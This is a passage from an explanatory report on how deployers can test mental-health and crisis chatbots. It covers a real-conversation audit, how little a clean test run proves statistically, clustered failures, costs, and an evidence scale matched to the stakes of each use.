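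They found real risk in 80 of these. Ash itself had given crisis resources in 77, and the other three concerned self-harm rather than suicide. The audit also found messages that a test writer would be unlikely to invent. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the filter missed it, but Ash responded with crisis resources.

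The result is encouraging but incomplete, because nobody read the conversations that the model had not flagged. Stamatis and colleagues therefore call their failure rate a lower bound. All three failures came from the first 10,000 conversations, where one flag in four readings triggered a review. The researchers required three flags for the second 10,000, so finding no failures there is less reassuring. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot. A deployer that copies the method should also have people read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

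The tests should be repeated whenever the vendor or developer changes something, as Tessa's upgrade showed. A more capable model can still be worse at a particular skill. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), language models scored 49 models on emotional support. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 for knowing when not to give advice, but its average over nine scores was only 0.32 lower. An instruction to listen and not solve problems raised GPT-5's score by 3.46. A deployer should therefore set a minimum for each important score rather than for the average. A short fixed set of tests is enough after a small edit to the documents, but a new model requires the whole test programme.

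### How much can a clean result prove?

For the company with 2,000 disclosures a year, the expected number of failures is 2,000 times the failure rate, but that rate is hard to determine.

Suppose the chatbot handles 100 independent test disclosures without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^100. At p = 3%, that chance is just under 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%, which still allows up to about 60 failures a year. Statisticians approximate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of tests when none fail.

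If the judge misses some failures, the company has to raise the limit further. For example, if the judge misses one failure in ten at random, the company has to divide the limit by 0.9.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a year among 2,000 disclosures | Highest plausible rate if the judge misses one failure in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | up to 60 | about 3.3% |
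| 300 | about 1% | up to 20 | about 1.1% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | up to 6 | about 0.33% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | up to 2 | about 0.11% |

One recommended run of VERA-MH has 200 conversations, about 180 of them with simulated users at some risk. Even if a chatbot made no mistakes in that run, its true failure rate could still be about 1.7%, or 33 failures a year at this company.

Tests that find no failures also can't show which of two versions is safer. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 runs per model typically produced no failure, so the runs could not show whether further training had made failures rarer. A deployer that compares its chatbot before and after an update will often face the same problem.

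Common failures are easier to test for. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 458 clean tests multiply by ten the odds that a chatbot fails 0.5% of the time rather than 1%. Testers can therefore learn a lot from a few hundred questions about refund rules, where a 1% error rate matters and they can look up the right answer. The same number of tests provides very little evidence about harms rarer than about one in a thousand.

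### Why real tests prove less than this

All these figures assume that the test cases are independent and resemble real contacts, and neither is true. If the 3,000 tests consist of 30 scenarios, each run 100 times, the company learns little about situations outside those 30. Even if the 30 scenarios are independent and the chatbot never fails in them, it could still fail in up to about one situation in ten.

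Failures do cluster like this. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model combinations produced no failure in three tries, while several prompts failed every time. A tester who misses those prompts will think the model is safe. The judge's mistakes can cluster too. If it always accepts a polite reply that ends the conversation, more tests won't reveal that fault.

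When a chatbot fails a test, engineers change it until it passes, and then run the same tests again. It passes the second time partly because they fitted the repair to those tests. The deployer needs to test the repaired chatbot on scenarios the engineers have never seen.

Tests can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. Stamatis and colleagues found much higher failure rates on published test sets than in Ash's real conversations. Test writers choose hard cases, and the researchers ran these sets without Ash's safety filter.

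### The case for stricter testing

A flaw in a chatbot affects everyone who uses it until somebody fixes it. A counsellor who forgets to ask about suicide, by contrast, fails only their own callers, and a colleague may notice the mistake.

Users usually can't check a chatbot's answers and seldom report the harm, so a company that launches first and waits for complaints may receive few and wrongly conclude that the chatbot works well.

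Suhas and colleagues cite a finding that only 16% of mental-health chatbots built on language models have been rigorously tested to see whether they help patients. Clinicians also miss signs of risk, but Stamatis and colleagues argue that such chatbots should meet a stricter standard because clinicians, unlike chatbots, need a licence and answer to outside bodies.

### The case against

Delaying a launch for testing can also harm people. Suppose a crisis line leaves 10,000 contacts a month unanswered, and a chatbot would help 12% of these people and harm 2%. Each month of testing would then deprive 1,200 people of help and spare 200 from harm. But nobody knows these percentages before testing, and if they were reversed, the delay would be well worth it. The argument for launching sooner is good for a crisis line that misses half its calls, but weak for a shop, whose customers can usually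 wait for an employee.

Small charities may not be able to pay for this testing. The main expense is writing varied scenarios and reading the results, not computing. Seventeen runs of VERA-MH, enough for 3,000 conversations with users at risk, would cost under $4,000. If a clinician needs ten minutes to read each conversation, 200 conversations would take about 33 hours and 3,000 would take 500 hours.

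Skilled testers can reduce the number of test prompts needed. In an example with invented rates, Kaur describes a tester who can draw a harmful reply from 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones. If this tester tries once and gets no harmful reply, the result is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a harm that occurs once in a thousand. Nobody has measured such rates for a real team, but the example supports spending a small testing budget on skilled testers.

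Live monitoring also finds cases that tests miss, such as Ash's user with the private code. It doesn't replace testing, though, because it finds a failure only after it has happened to someone.

Finally, companies learn to pass the test. VERA-MH's profiles are public, and Belli and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could tune a chatbot to them or report only its best results. A regulator could keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly. It would also have to run the test itself or pay someone independent to do it.

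### Matching the tests to the stakes

Proposals differ mainly in what must be proved and by whom. According to Digital Health Insights, a Stanford team that studied therapy chatbots wants developers to demonstrate safety before release. Stamatis and colleagues want continuous checks of real conversations instead of a one-time certificate, which would suit a company that already has a product on the market. Kaur wants organisations to calculate beforehand what a test can establish, and to provide other kinds of evidence for harms too rare to measure. Bentley and colleagues suggest that the rubric may have to differ, for instance between wellness tools and regulated devices, or between chatbots with and without a clinician involved.

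These ideas fit together if the amount of proof rises with the possible harm. A scale might look like this:

| Use | Evidence before launch | Who has to be convinced |
|---|---|---|
| Shop chatbot that can't pay out money | A few hundred questions with known answers, and a check that a crisis message brings up the right helpline | The shop's own manager, who keeps the results |
| Bank, utility or benefits office | The same, plus varied crisis conversations, handoff tests at night and a small launch | An outside reviewer |
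| Charity for people with a mental illness | The same, with clinicians and former service users writing the scenarios and reading the replies | Independent clinicians |
| Crisis line, for contacts that nobody would answer | A supervised trial that compares the chatbot with no answer | An ethics board and independent clinicians |
| Crisis line, in place of counsellors | A trial that compares the chatbot with counsellors | The same, with a much higher bar |

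The last two rows could involve the same software, but they need different evidence because without the chatbot, the caller would reach no one in one case and a trained person in the other.

Requiring every deployer to prove a failure rate below 0.1% would be a mistake. Hardly any could do so honestly, and some would produce 3,000 near-identical tests to satisfy the rule. The rule would also hold chatbots to a standard that the counsellors in the study of American crisis centres fell far short of. Where tests can't show that the model is reliable enough, a deployer can rely on it less. For example, software can send a fixed message with the right helpline number whenever a filter finds signs of danger, which needs far less testing than a referral the model writes.

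Deployers should have to show that a chatbot is safe enough to launch, because they decide to replace or supplement their staff and know best who contacts them. To do this, they need evidence from the vendor about the model, the filters and every later change. A vendor that serves fifty charities can run the costly general tests once and share the results with all of them. Each charity would then have to test only what is specific to it, such as how the chatbot uses its documents, hands conversations over to its staff and responds to the people who write to it.
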